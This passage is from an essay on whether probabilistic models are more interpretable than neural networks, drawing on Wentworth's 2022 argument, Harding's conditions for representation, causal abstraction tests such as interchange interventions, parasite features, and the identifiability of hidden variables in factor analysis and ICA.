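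Pearl's article *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019) lists transparency and testability together as benefits of such diagrams. A diagram is transparent, in his sense, if analysts can see its assumptions and judge whether they are plausible. He thinks this comes naturally, because the arrows resemble the way researchers already think about cause and effect. The assumptions are testable if analysts can compare them with data. Analysts can use a rule called d-separation to work out which variables should be independent, and under what conditions, if the diagram is right. In the garden network, for example, no arrow connects rain and the sprinkler, and they have no common cause, so it should rain on about 20% of days whether or not the sprinkler is on.

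If we replace the labels with random strings, that test still works because it only compares two columns of data, but we can no longer judge whether the diagram is plausible. A gardener reading the original labels could object that her sprinkler has a rain sensor, so the diagram needs an arrow from rain to the sprinkler. If the labels were random strings, she couldn't use what she knows about her sprinkler to notice the missing arrow.

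So Pearl could accept Wentworth's claim that much of these models' apparent readability comes from their labels. He treats a causal diagram mainly as a way for researchers to state assumptions to people who know what the variables mean, and relying on labels is fine for that purpose. But this case for transparency doesn't extend to a hidden variable that an algorithm added because it improved the fit. Such a variable doesn't represent anyone's assumption, and an expert can't judge whether its arrows are plausible.

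Pearl also has a more general complaint about deep learning. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he argues that people can teach and question each other, even though their brains are opaque too, because they share a language of cause and effect. He worries that nobody could have a meaningful conversation with machines as opaque as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. His concern is whether people and machines share concepts and can reason together, which goes beyond Wentworth's definition of interpretability.

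### Other meanings of interpretability

Wentworth anticipates that readers will find his criticism of causal diagrams unfair, because the diagrams were never meant to connect labels to objects. He agrees that they weren't, but replies that making this connection is "exactly what interpretability is all about". Several participants rejected this claim, which is premise 2.

One proposal is that an interpretable model is one that people can reason about without running experiments on it as a black box. In *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his side of the discussion, Khripin gives the example of a tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in deciduous forests in autumn and winter. Khripin considers the detector interpretable, though not robust, because he thinks the purpose of interpretability is to understand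 why a system might be wrong. In his own work, he also trained a small neural network to approximate a physical system. With a linear model, he could easily guarantee that the output would change smoothly, and always in the same direction, in regions where he had no data. Getting the same guarantee for a sufficiently complex network took considerable effort.

Wentworth replied that he would call the green-pixel detector "not interpretable", because it is wrong to interpret it as a tree detector, and people who rely on that interpretation will get into trouble. He is right about the label "tree detector", but this doesn't answer the objection. Khripin knows from reading the code that the program detects green pixels. In Wentworth's own terms, he has connected an internal variable to something in the world by following the structure. Khripin also points out that every system fails under some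 conditions, and that a tree detector that works only in daylight is perfectly usable. The difficulty with a trained network is that some of its limits depend on its training data. If a species of tree was rare in the data, it is hard to tell how well the network will recognise it, or why it rejected a particular sequoia.

People who use models in practice often need this broader kind of interpretability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, mentions that typos in the inputs to black-box models may have led to people spending extra years in prison, and that interpretable models might have made such errors easy to avoid. Users also have a much harder time troubleshooting a black box when the data change after it goes into use. To find a mistyped input, they need to know what the inputs are called and also see how they affect the result. These cases support the objection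 to premise 2, but they don't show that probabilistic models as a family do better, since the survey contrasts black boxes with interpretable models of any kind.

People may be unable to reason reliably about a large model even if it has labels and a simple structure. *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an earlier KDnuggets article (2015), makes this point about linear models. As in Lipton's flu example, the weight on one input depends on which others are available, and these effects are hard to sort out with thousands or millions of inputs. It concludes that deep networks may be harder to understand than linear models when there are few inputs, but that this isn't clear for large data sets with highly correlated inputs.

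Another commenter in the 2022 discussion thought Wentworth was measuring the wrong distance. The commenter drew a real tree, the English word "tree" and the program's idea of a tree as three separate points. On this view, a program is interpretable if its idea of a tree is close to the person's, whereas Wentworth mostly discusses how close the program's idea is to real trees. These distances can differ, because a network might track a real pattern for which people have no concept, or it might share a person's mistaken concept. The commenter would call the second case a form of deception, since the system would be catering to the person's mistakes.

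Both connections seem necessary for a name to be true and useful. If a hidden variable tracks something real but nobody has a concept for it, researchers can at best describe it at length. Models whose variables people chose therefore have an advantage, because people choose variables they have concepts for, but this doesn't extend to a Bayes net whose hidden variables came from an algorithm.

If we accept the objections to premise 2, Wentworth's conclusion no longer follows. Even if both families were equally hard to connect to the world, one could still be easier to reason about, debug or check for bias.

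### Checking a node and checking a neuron

Premise 3 has some initial plausibility. Suppose an image-recognition system contains a node labelled "tree". To check the label, a researcher would show the system photographs with and without trees, including difficult ones such as bare trees in winter and tall green hedges, and record when the node switches on. She would run the same test with the same photographs on a neuron that seems to respond to trees, so the label has no role in the test.

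But the label does help her choose the test. It is a hypothesis about what the node tracks, and without it she might have to try hundreds of other concepts before she thought of trees. Wentworth, however, suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is winning the capabilities race, because it is at least obvious that nobody understands the resulting systems, whereas people may think they know what a node called "sprinkler" means when they don't. That is a good reason to test labels before trusting them, but not to do without them.

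A self-described outsider to the field raised a different difficulty for premise 3, arguing that probabilistic models seem more readable because their variables are decided in advance, not because they have labels. The builder of a Bayes net has already settled what its variables are, even if every name in it is a random string. In a neural network, researchers have to find the features before they can test any of them. They can't be sure they have divided up the network in the right places, and another training run may produce different features.

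Wentworth's remark that single neurons are probably the wrong things to look at seems to support this objection. But he also says in the discussion that when a system is big enough for abstraction to matter, changing single nodes is the wrong way to intervene on high-level things even in a probabilistic causal model, which works as a reply. This seems right for a large Bayes net learned from images, where hundreds of hidden nodes might jointly represent a tree. In the garden network, though, a single node represents rain, and nobody has to search for it.

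### Symbols that engineers ground

Another participant asked whether engineers solve this problem when they build a model, since they decide which concept each symbol represents and can define how the symbol depends on the system's inputs. Grounding is the connection between an internal variable and the thing it is supposed to stand for. In a traditional system, the value of "season" may come from a calendar, and the value of "sprinkler" from a watering schedule or a sensor on the valve. If there is a sensor, an engineer can inspect it to check the sprinkler node. The participant doubted that grounding is similar in a model that people engineered completely and one that training produced.

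Wentworth replied that large programs written by people are also uninterpretable, for the same reasons. Their variables stop matching what they supposedly represent, he said, and many common bugs are of this kind. For example, a programmer might create a variable called days_since_login, and a colleague might later write code that also resets it whenever a user changes a password, so the name no longer describes the value. Wentworth added that, for systems of the same size, the problem is "much more severe" when the system is dynamically generated, meaning that a process such as training produced it.

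His critics thought this addition conceded their point. One replied that if the problem is much more severe for generated systems, Wentworth can't claim that deep learning is at least as interpretable as probabilistic or logical systems, which nobody had called perfectly interpretable. The participant who had raised the objection added that errors by human programmers seem easier to correct than errors from a completely opaque labelling process.

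An engineer who discovers that days_since_login also changes after a password reset can restore the variable's intended meaning, because she knows what it was. A hidden unit in a trained network never had an intended meaning to restore. Even if it responds to trees in 95 photographs out of 100, no one can say whether the other five are errors or whether the unit tracks something slightly different from trees.

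Wentworth answered that a fair comparison needs learned models on both sides. He argued that probabilistic and logical models can solve any problem that deep learning can, but not if a person writes their whole structure by hand. They would have to be dynamically generated too, and would then lose the advantage that engineers gave them.

This reply depends on how much people can achieve by hand. A participant who defended hybrid and symbolic approaches mentioned the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition based on a difficult computer game, in which systems without neural networks did better than systems with them. So for some tasks, at least at that time, the comparison with hand-written systems was fair. Writing down general knowledge of the world is much harder to imagine. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, doesn't think programmers could realistically put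 facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into the source code of an artificial general intelligence. He adds that if somebody managed it, the code would be so long and complex that it would be basically inscrutable, because there are many types of tire, some aren't black, and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy.

Wentworth's reply therefore seems right for systems with broad knowledge. But it leaves him defending a narrower claim, that learned models in both families have the same problem, rather than that neural networks are as interpretable as probabilistic models in general. His admission about generated systems is consistent with this narrower claim, because it compares hand-written systems with generated ones, not probabilistic models with neural networks.

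### Learning numbers and learning variables

The exchange about engineers seems to support the participant who blamed the "learning" in "deep learning". The philosophy paper *Understanding, Idealization and Explainable AI* similarly attributes the opacity of AI systems partly to their being trained rather than explicitly programmed, but also to the complexity of the functions they compute.

But learning makes it harder to say what a variable means only when the algorithm determines what the variables are. An algorithm that only estimates probabilities or chooses arrows doesn't cause this problem.

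This explains why people who routinely fit probabilistic models to data can still regard them as readable. *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion on the forum of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, describes a model in which something moves between several states. The software estimates the transition rates from data, and they are easy to interpret because a person defined the states. A participant also admits that Bayesian models can be "utterly opaque" if they aren't written to be understood. But modellers can write understandable ones, and readers generally expect them to.

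People who train deep networks normally let the algorithm choose the hidden variables, because choosing them by hand would give up much of what makes the method useful. The two communities' usual practices therefore differ sharply, although the mathematics of neither family requires them. In Adler's terms, this is at most a superficial difference in kind between the families, because the origin of the variables explains it.

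Accurate labels would also solve only part of the problem. In a reply to Khripin, Nathan Helm-Burger imagines converting a deep network into a Bayes net with a billion nodes, each with a few accurate paragraphs about what it tracks in the world. He thinks the result would be more interpretable than the original network, so he rejects the claim that the two are exactly equal. But its complexity would still overwhelm readers, and he wouldn't trust it with critical decisions. He guesses, from intuition, that if safely using large models for such decisions required closing an interpretability gap of 1,000 units, the conversion would close between one and five. His view shows how someone can disagree with Wentworth's title but accept most of his practical point.

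A later reviewer of the post took a similar view, calling the title too strong and suggesting "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" instead. He also thought that Wentworth should have distinguished today's typical probabilistic programs, which have a handful of interpretable parameters, from the ones that general intelligence would require, which would have billions of unlabelled nodes inferred from data.

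Wentworth's argument supports a narrower conclusion about naming interpretability in models whose hidden variables came from an algorithm. Knowing that such a model is probabilistic doesn't tell a researcher what a hidden variable stands for, and the researcher has to find out by much the same methods as for a neuron. The argument doesn't show that probabilistic models and neural networks are equally easy to follow, and it doesn't apply to models whose variables a person chose and connected to a source of data.

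## What it takes for a model's part to stand for something in the world

To find out what a hidden variable stands for, a researcher needs some idea of what would make an answer right or wrong. Usage in machine learning doesn't help much, because engineers often call any activation inside a network a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly. For them, the claim that part of a system represents something should help explain why the system succeeds or fails at a task.

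Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, brings this stricter notion to language models. Suppose engineers train BERT, an early language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This can only be true or false if there is a fact about what BERT's activations represent. Harding proposes three conditions for a set of activations to represent a property:

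- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

She offers these as building blocks that many theories of representation share, not as a strict definition.

### Testing for information, use and error

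Harding uses a probe to test whether a network's activations contain information about a property. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. If it does well on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may never use it.

To test whether a network uses its information about a property, a researcher changes the activations so that probes can no longer read off the property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Changing nothing else is hard. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher removes the information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and the preference disappears. This may be because BERT was using that information, but the change may also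 have scrambled the activations' information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which could explain the result just as well.

To test for error, the researcher does the opposite, taking an input that the network gets wrong and shifting the activations until the probes read the correct value. If BERT accepts the sentence about waltzes once its activations indicate a noun, the proposed explanation has passed a serious test.

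All of these tests use probes as substitutes for whatever the later layers do with the activations. Harding notes that engineers can fully describe the low-level calculations in those layers and still learn very little about how the layers handle properties like "noun". She considers it an open problem which probes are reasonable substitutes.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the requirements of information and use but drops the one about error. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one, so errors in a representation need not explain any failure. Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented, where robust behaviour is behaviour that survives small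 changes in circumstances.

The example shows that errors can be harmless, but Harding requires only that they be possible. That requirement is hard to drop when we are asking whether a label is true. If nothing could count as the "tree" variable misrepresenting a tree, then calling it a tree variable means only that it correlates with trees.

### The detector that looks for green pixels

Khripin and Wentworth disagreed in 2022 about whether a program that finds trees by looking for green pixels is interpretable. Harding's conditions help sort out that dispute.

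Suppose half of a collection of summer photographs contain trees. The program has one internal variable, which switches on when a photograph has enough green in it. This happens for 90% of the photographs with trees and 20% of those without. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The variable's information about trees is the uncertainty before looking at it minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

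information = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 bits

Most trees are bare in winter. If the variable switches on for 20% of winter photographs with trees and 20% of those without, it carries no information about whether a winter photograph contains a tree.

So on summer photographs, the variable meets all three conditions for representing trees. It carries the information, the program's answer depends on it, and it can be wrong, for example by switching on for a hedge. Switching it off by hand in that case would correct the answer. On winter photographs it fails the first condition. Harding accepts this kind of result because she defines representation relative to a task. Yetman objects that a representation ought to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto explains how someone gets between any two points in the city. By that standard, the variable has a weak claim to represent trees, since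 it fails when the season changes.

The variable also carries information about green pixels, and the program uses that too. Harding's test for use can't show whether the variable stands for trees or for green, because there is only one variable, and any change that removes its information about trees also removes its information about green. Photographs that show one without the other, such as a green hedge or a bare oak, do separate the two. In both cases, the variable tracks green.

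"Green pixels" is therefore a true name for the variable all year round, whereas "tree" describes what green pixels usually indicate in summer.

Harding's and Yetman's conditions don't favour either family of models. Neural networks would differ in kind from probabilistic models in this respect only if their parts couldn't meet the conditions, or if the parts of probabilistic models met them automatically.

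Yetman argues that at least some language models contain representations in the demanding sense. Part of the evidence is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on move sequences from the board game Othello without telling it the rules. They left a quarter of the possible game tree out of the training data, and the network still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games drawn from the whole tree, which a table of memorised games couldn't do. Yetman grants that such a test isn't conclusive evidence of representation, and takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only features of text. Still, the result makes it hard to defend the claim that no neural network has representations.

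### Models in which every part has a counterpart

A more promising claim is that neural networks contain many parts that represent nothing, whereas in some other models every part represents something. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) calls a model elementwise representational if all its variables, relations and parameters represent something in the phenomenon scientists want to study. Newton's model of two bodies attracting each other is an example. Scientists can learn something about the world from each part of such a model. They can usually add another aspect of the phenomenon and keep most of the old model.

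Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with Laura, an imaginary researcher who uses real data from Portuguese schools. She wants to know how students' language skills relate to their mathematical skills, and fits a linear model with one predictor. Both grades run from 0 to 20, and the average grade in Portuguese is 12.55:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

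Each number has a meaning. The model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and 0.77 more for each additional point in Portuguese. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.63 to 0.91, so Laura can conclude that the two skills are positively related, provided her assumptions about the data hold.

She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available student attributes, such as age and parents' education. The mean squared error on students outside the training data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, or from a typical error of 4 grade points to about 3. But she can no longer interpret the parameters, because a large weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the other weights. She chose three layers based on rules of thumb and predictive performance, so the number of layers does not represent anything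 about students.

The two errors don't fairly measure what Laura gains by giving up readable parameters, because the linear model had one predictor and the network had all of them. The improvement may come partly or even wholly from the additional information. Laura could also add predictors to the linear model, and each would have its own slope. Freiesleben and colleagues say they strongly simplify the example and don't claim it needs machine learning. But the difference in what the parameters mean doesn't depend on this comparison. Even a neural network with the Portuguese grade as its only input and a few hidden units would have weights that correspond to nothing about students.

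This is therefore a better argument for a difference in kind than one based on size. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the philosopher Florian Boge, among others, for the view that weights, activation functions and network structure have no counterpart in the phenomenon. They trace the opacity of machine learning to two sources, the complexity of the models and an unclear connection between model and phenomenon. Shrinking a network until a person can step through it removes the complexity, but may leave the connection just as unclear.

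Studying a trained network closely may not reveal the missing counterparts. Freiesleben and colleagues call the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise". Their example is a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Even when a unit seems to match one concept, changing its activation often doesn't affect the prediction as changing the concept should. Some training methods also discourage individually interpretable units. Dropout, for example, randomly switches units off during training, so the network can't rely on any single one.

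This is good evidence against naming a network's units one at a time. It is weaker evidence against naming larger patterns of activation, which may correspond to concepts even if no single unit does. Experiments would have to show how well people can name those patterns. Freiesleben and colleagues also mention generative adversarial networks as an exception, because researchers have linked changes in individual parts of these networks to changes in particular objects in the generated images.

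### Learning about the world from the whole model

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can often use a model to understand a phenomenon even if the model's parts have no counterparts in the world. She calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon "link uncertainty". According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), Sullivan thinks an opaque model can still provide genuine understanding if there is enough empirical evidence for the link. Without that evidence, a model can only suggest how the phenomenon might work.

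Her point also applies to readable models. Anyone can read the program that looks for green pixels, but the code contains no evidence that green pixels indicate trees. That evidence comes from knowing about trees, and it doesn't apply in winter, when many trees have no leaves. A completely transparent model may therefore have a worse link to the world than an opaque one.

Freiesleben and colleagues likewise suggest treating a neural network as representing the phenomenon only as a whole, which they call holistic representationality. A well-trained network approximates the relationship between its inputs and its output, and scientists can study that relationship without interpreting any weights. To find out how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades, Laura averages the network's predictions for the students at each Portuguese grade. Because she regards the grades as noisy measurements,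 she also adds copies of the data with each Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points.

The resulting curve shows a strong relationship for Portuguese grades from about 8 to 17, and little outside that range. Laura can be confident about the middle of the curve, but there were few students below 8, and the confidence intervals are wide at both ends. The intervals also assume that the training method would find the best possible predictor on average over many training sets, which nobody can test.

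Laura has learned something about students from a network whose weights mean nothing to her. She could do this because she knows what the inputs and the output represent. The method doesn't give meaning to the hidden units and isn't meant to. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish scientists, who trust a model and want to learn from it, from auditors, who distrust it and want to check it. An auditor may need to know what happens inside the network, including for combinations of inputs that never occur in reality. Evidence about the model as a whole can't fully replace readable parts for that purpose.

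### Where the counterparts come from

Freiesleben and colleagues contrast traditional scientific models with machine learning, which is not the same as contrasting probabilistic models with neural networks. They say a model becomes elementwise representational "through model construction". Scientists carefully choose a small number of variables and limit the relations between them to forms they understand. If they find a part with no meaning, they interpret it or remove it.

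Whether part of a model stands for something in the world has little to do with the model's mathematical family, as Laura's linear model shows. A statistician would say the model gives a normal distribution of mathematics grades for each Portuguese grade. But its formula is also that of a neural network with one input, no hidden units, a weight of 0.77 and a bias. If she trained that network to minimise the squared error, she would get the same slope, and it would mean the same thing.

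Her second model has hidden units that don't stand for anything in the world. The same would be true of hidden nodes that an algorithm added to a Bayes net, because nobody would have chosen counterparts for them. But the hidden units in the hand-written network for wet ground do stand for things: rain, the sprinkler and both together. So probabilistic form is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's parts to stand for something in the world.

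The word "all" in the definition also makes the property look more absolute than it is. A model with 99 meaningful parameters and one meaningless one fails, and so does a model with no meaningful parameters. In Adler's terms, both differ in kind from a model that passes, but most people would find the first much easier to understand than the second.

The difference between probabilistic models and neural networks here comes from how people usually build them, so it is at most superficial in Adler's sense, like the difference in where their hidden variables come from.

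### A hidden variable that drifts away from its name

Even when a person chooses what a hidden variable stands for, the variable can come to stand for something else when the model is fitted to data. This can happen when the model is misspecified, meaning that some of its assumptions about the process that produced the data are false.

Suppose an engineer wants to infer rain from sensors that record whether a lawn and a path are wet. She has no rain gauge, so rain is a hidden variable in her Bayes net, with arrows to lawn and path. She assumes that nothing else wets both of them. In fact it rains on 20% of days, a sprinkler runs on 30% of days regardless of the weather, and either one soaks the lawn and the path completely. They are therefore both wet on

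1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, or 44% of days

and both dry on the rest. The engineer lets an algorithm estimate all the probabilities. It can match the data perfectly by switching the hidden variable on for exactly the 44% of days when everything is wet. She still calls the variable "rain", but it rained on only 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45%, of the days when it is on.

More data of the same type won't help, because the model already fits perfectly. What the variable tracks also depends on where the data come from. In a garden where the sprinkler runs on 60% of days, the variable would be on for 68% of days, with rain on only 29% of those.

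Harding's test for error correctly shows that the label is wrong. If the sprinkler is on, it isn't raining, and a researcher switches the variable off to match the weather, the model predicts a dry path and its prediction gets worse. So the model doesn't use the variable to represent rain, and "water fell on the garden" would be a better name.

The engineer could have caught the mistake by looking up the weather records and fixing the probability of rain at 0.2. No choice of the other probabilities would then have matched the sensor data, which would have given her a reason to suspect the structure of her model. A written-down assumption can be checked this way, but only by someone who has the outside knowledge and thinks to use it, because the fitted model contains no sign that the name is false.

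As with days_since_login, the engineer knows what she meant the variable to stand for, so she can say exactly what went wrong once she has a rain gauge. But if the data are consistent with several meanings, no one can tell which is right by collecting more of the same data.

### Testing a proposed meaning by intervention

Researchers often want to test a claim about several parts of a network at once, such as that the network carries out a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such claims are true. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can match parts of the network with the algorithm's variables so that corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability.

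Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and returns 1 if the two results agree. A neural network for the same task has a pair of hidden units that compute g(x₁ − x₂) and g(x₂ − x₁), where g turns negative numbers into zero. Both units are zero exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so the pair should correspond to the result of the algorithm's first check.

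To test this, a researcher can run the network on the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. The first two inputs differ and the last two are equal, so the answers differ and the result is 0. She then runs the network on 1, 1, 0, 1, where the first two inputs are equal, and copies the pair's activations from this run into the earlier one. If the pair stands for the first answer, the network should now behave as if both answers were "yes" and return 1, which it does. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and they score a proposed match by how often the network's output after a swap agrees with the algorithm's.

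In a large trained network, a concept rarely has its own pair of units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates without losing information. They make the swap in the new coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search learns the map from data. Its original form searches only over rotations, in line with the hypothesis that networks encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of their activation space.

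Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be anything, researchers can match any network with any algorithm for the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer retains enough information to tell all inputs apart and that suitable activations in each layer can produce any output. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough map can recover the inputs, work out what the algorithm would return after the swap, and choose activations that make the network return it. The match then results from the map's own computation, so researchers learn nothing about the network from it.

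Their experiments show that this happens in practice. In one task, a language model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a flexible map, the match was perfect even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Rotations and similar linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. On a task much like the one with the four inputs, flexible maps reached over 80% with an untrained network. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables had become harder to find in the last layer, but this pattern disappeared with flexible maps.

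Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. The test can still be defended, because their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Philosophers faced a similar problem earlier, when critics argued that a loose enough mapping would let almost any physical system count as carrying out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues, who discuss that history, think such questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. A match that holds up in situations unlike those used to find it is much better evidence than a high score alone.

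The obvious repair is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, but the repair assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, which may be false for some of them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) also show in *Parasite Features* that even a rotation, which is a linear map, can produce a false match. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so it has no effect on the output.

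Suppose the neuron is at −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and a separate direction, which controls the verb, is at −0.5 for both because both are singular. A researcher swaps activations along a diagonal that combines the two. Copying this diagonal component from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both coordinates by 1. The verb direction goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model switches from "is" to "are". This wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

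Such false matches, which the paper calls parasite features, also occur in real language models. They appeared with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The paper concludes that the right behaviour under intervention is necessary for a match to be faithful, but not sufficient.

In terms of Harding's conditions, one direction in the example carries the information and another affects the output, but the model never passes anything from the first to the second; only the researcher's swap connects them. Finding information and influence in the same part of a network is therefore not enough to show that the part represents something. The network must also use that information when nobody is intervening.

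Someone who builds a small Bayes net doesn't have to search through possible maps, although her labels may still be false, as the rain variable shows. But if a large learned Bayes net spreads a concept over many hidden nodes, a researcher needs a map there too. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two causal models under intervention doesn't by itself show where the simpler model's variables are in the more detailed one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved their theorem only for deterministic algorithms and left random ones for later work, so it doesn't automatically extend to Bayes nets. Still, writing a model in terms of probabilities doesn't tell a researcher which maps to allow, so she would need some other reason to trust the one she found.

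## Whether data settle what a hidden variable means

The engineer who tried to infer rain from two sensors went wrong because she forgot that a sprinkler could wet both. Even if all her assumptions had been true and she could collect unlimited data, she might have been unable to say what her hidden variable stood for, because different accounts of the hidden part of a model can predict exactly the same observations.

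Statisticians call a model identifiable if this can't happen. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, define the property in terms of two choices of parameters, θ and θ′. If both give the same distribution over the observed variables, they must be the same choice:

if p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for every x, then θ = θ′

Few models with hidden variables pass this test as stated, so statisticians usually ask for identifiability up to harmless changes, such as renumbering the hidden variables.

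Stating a joint distribution doesn't make a model identifiable, because the data contain only the observed variables. Khemakhem and colleagues write that a trained variational autoencoder's distribution over the observed variables is meaningful, but that without identifiability the other distributions it learns are generally "quite meaningless".

### Two sets of factors for the same test scores

Factor analysis is an old probabilistic model that explains the correlations between measurements by a few hidden factors. Suppose a school tests its pupils in vocabulary, arithmetic and word problems. Each pupil has two hidden factors, a₁ and a₂, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores, measured from the average, are:

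vocabulary = a₁ + noise

arithmetic = a₂ + noise

word problems = a₁ + a₂ + noise

It is tempting to call a₁ verbal skill and a₂ numerical skill. But we can also describe the same pupils with two other factors:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂) / √2

b₂ = (a₂ − a₁) / √2

If we plot each pupil as a point, this amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The new factors are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers that say how strongly each test depends on each factor, called loadings, change as follows:

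| Test | Loadings on a₁ and a₂ | Loadings on b₁ and b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Word problems | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Now b₁ looks like general ability, and b₂ looks like a leaning towards numbers over words.

To get the covariance of two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. For vocabulary and arithmetic, this gives 0 in the first description and 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0 in the second. For vocabulary and word problems, it gives 1 in the first and 0.71 × 1.41 = 1 in the second. The remaining covariance and the variances match too. Because everything is normally distributed, the means and covariances determine the whole distribution of scores. The two descriptions therefore predict the same distribution, and testing more pupils wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Rotating the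 factors by any other angle also leaves this distribution unchanged.

A pupil with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0 has b₁ = 1.41 and b₂ = −1.41. In the first description she has strong verbal skills and average numerical ones, and in the second she is an able pupil who is better with words than with numbers. The choice of description matters to a tutor who can raise one factor without changing the other. Raising a₂ would leave her vocabulary score unchanged, whereas raising b₁ would improve all three scores.

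Khemakhem and colleagues use the same rotation to show that an ordinary variational autoencoder is unidentifiable, because its decoder can begin by undoing any rotation of the hidden variables. They also prove that the problem arises for any distribution over the hidden variables that doesn't depend on something observed, not just for normal distributions.

### Swapped labels and reversed arrows

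Some forms of non-uniqueness are much less serious. A mixture model assumes that each observation comes from one of several hidden groups. Suppose an algorithm finds two groups of days in a soil-moisture sensor's readings, with averages of 80 and 20. It may label the wet days group 1 and the dry days group 2, or the reverse, and both labelings fit the data equally well. Statisticians call this label switching. Ten groups can be labeled in 3,628,800 ways.

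Label switching can spoil a calculation. If a program swaps the two groups' labels halfway through a long run and then averages the results, it will report an average of 50 for both groups. But the switch doesn't make the groups harder to understand, because the same days are still grouped together. Rotating the factors, in contrast, changes which pupils count as similar on a given factor.

Bayes nets without hidden variables have a related problem with their arrows. If we leave the sprinkler out of the garden network and draw the arrow from rain to wet ground, the probability of rain together with wet ground is 0.2 × 0.927, or about 0.185. Drawing the arrow from wet ground to rain gives the same answer, 0.3774 × 0.491. Both graphs can represent any distribution over the two variables, so we can't tell from observations which way the arrow should go.

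With three variables, data can sometimes settle the direction of an arrow. The graphs "rain → wet → slippery", "rain ← wet → slippery" and "rain ← wet ← slippery" all imply only that rain and slipperiness are independent once we know whether the ground is wet, so observational data can't distinguish them. But a graph in which rain and a sprinkler both point to wet ground implies that the two causes are independent until we observe the ground. An algorithm that scores graphs against data can therefore establish some arrows but not others. The nodes keep their meaning, since it comes from the data columns, but the data may not support the causal claim that an arrow seems to make.

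### Independent factors and nonlinear mixing

The rotation of a₁ and a₂ worked because the factors were normally distributed. If each factor is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the pupils fill a square, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. The new factors are no longer independent, because b₂ must be 0 when b₁ has its highest value, 1.41, but can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41 when b₁ is 0. Anyone who assumes that the true factors are independent can therefore rule this rotation out.

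Independent component analysis (ICA) is classically used to separate signals that have been mixed together, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources are independent and not normally distributed, the sources are identifiable up to their order and scale.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this result doesn't extend to nonlinear mixing. In the test-score example, we can stretch each evenly spread factor until it has a normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and then reverse the stretching. This gives two new factors that are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the originals. A pupil at the 90th percentile of the first factor and the 50th of the second ends up at the 82nd and the 18th. The new factors can't produce the same test scores if scores must be weighted sums of the factors,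 but they can if scores may be any function of them.

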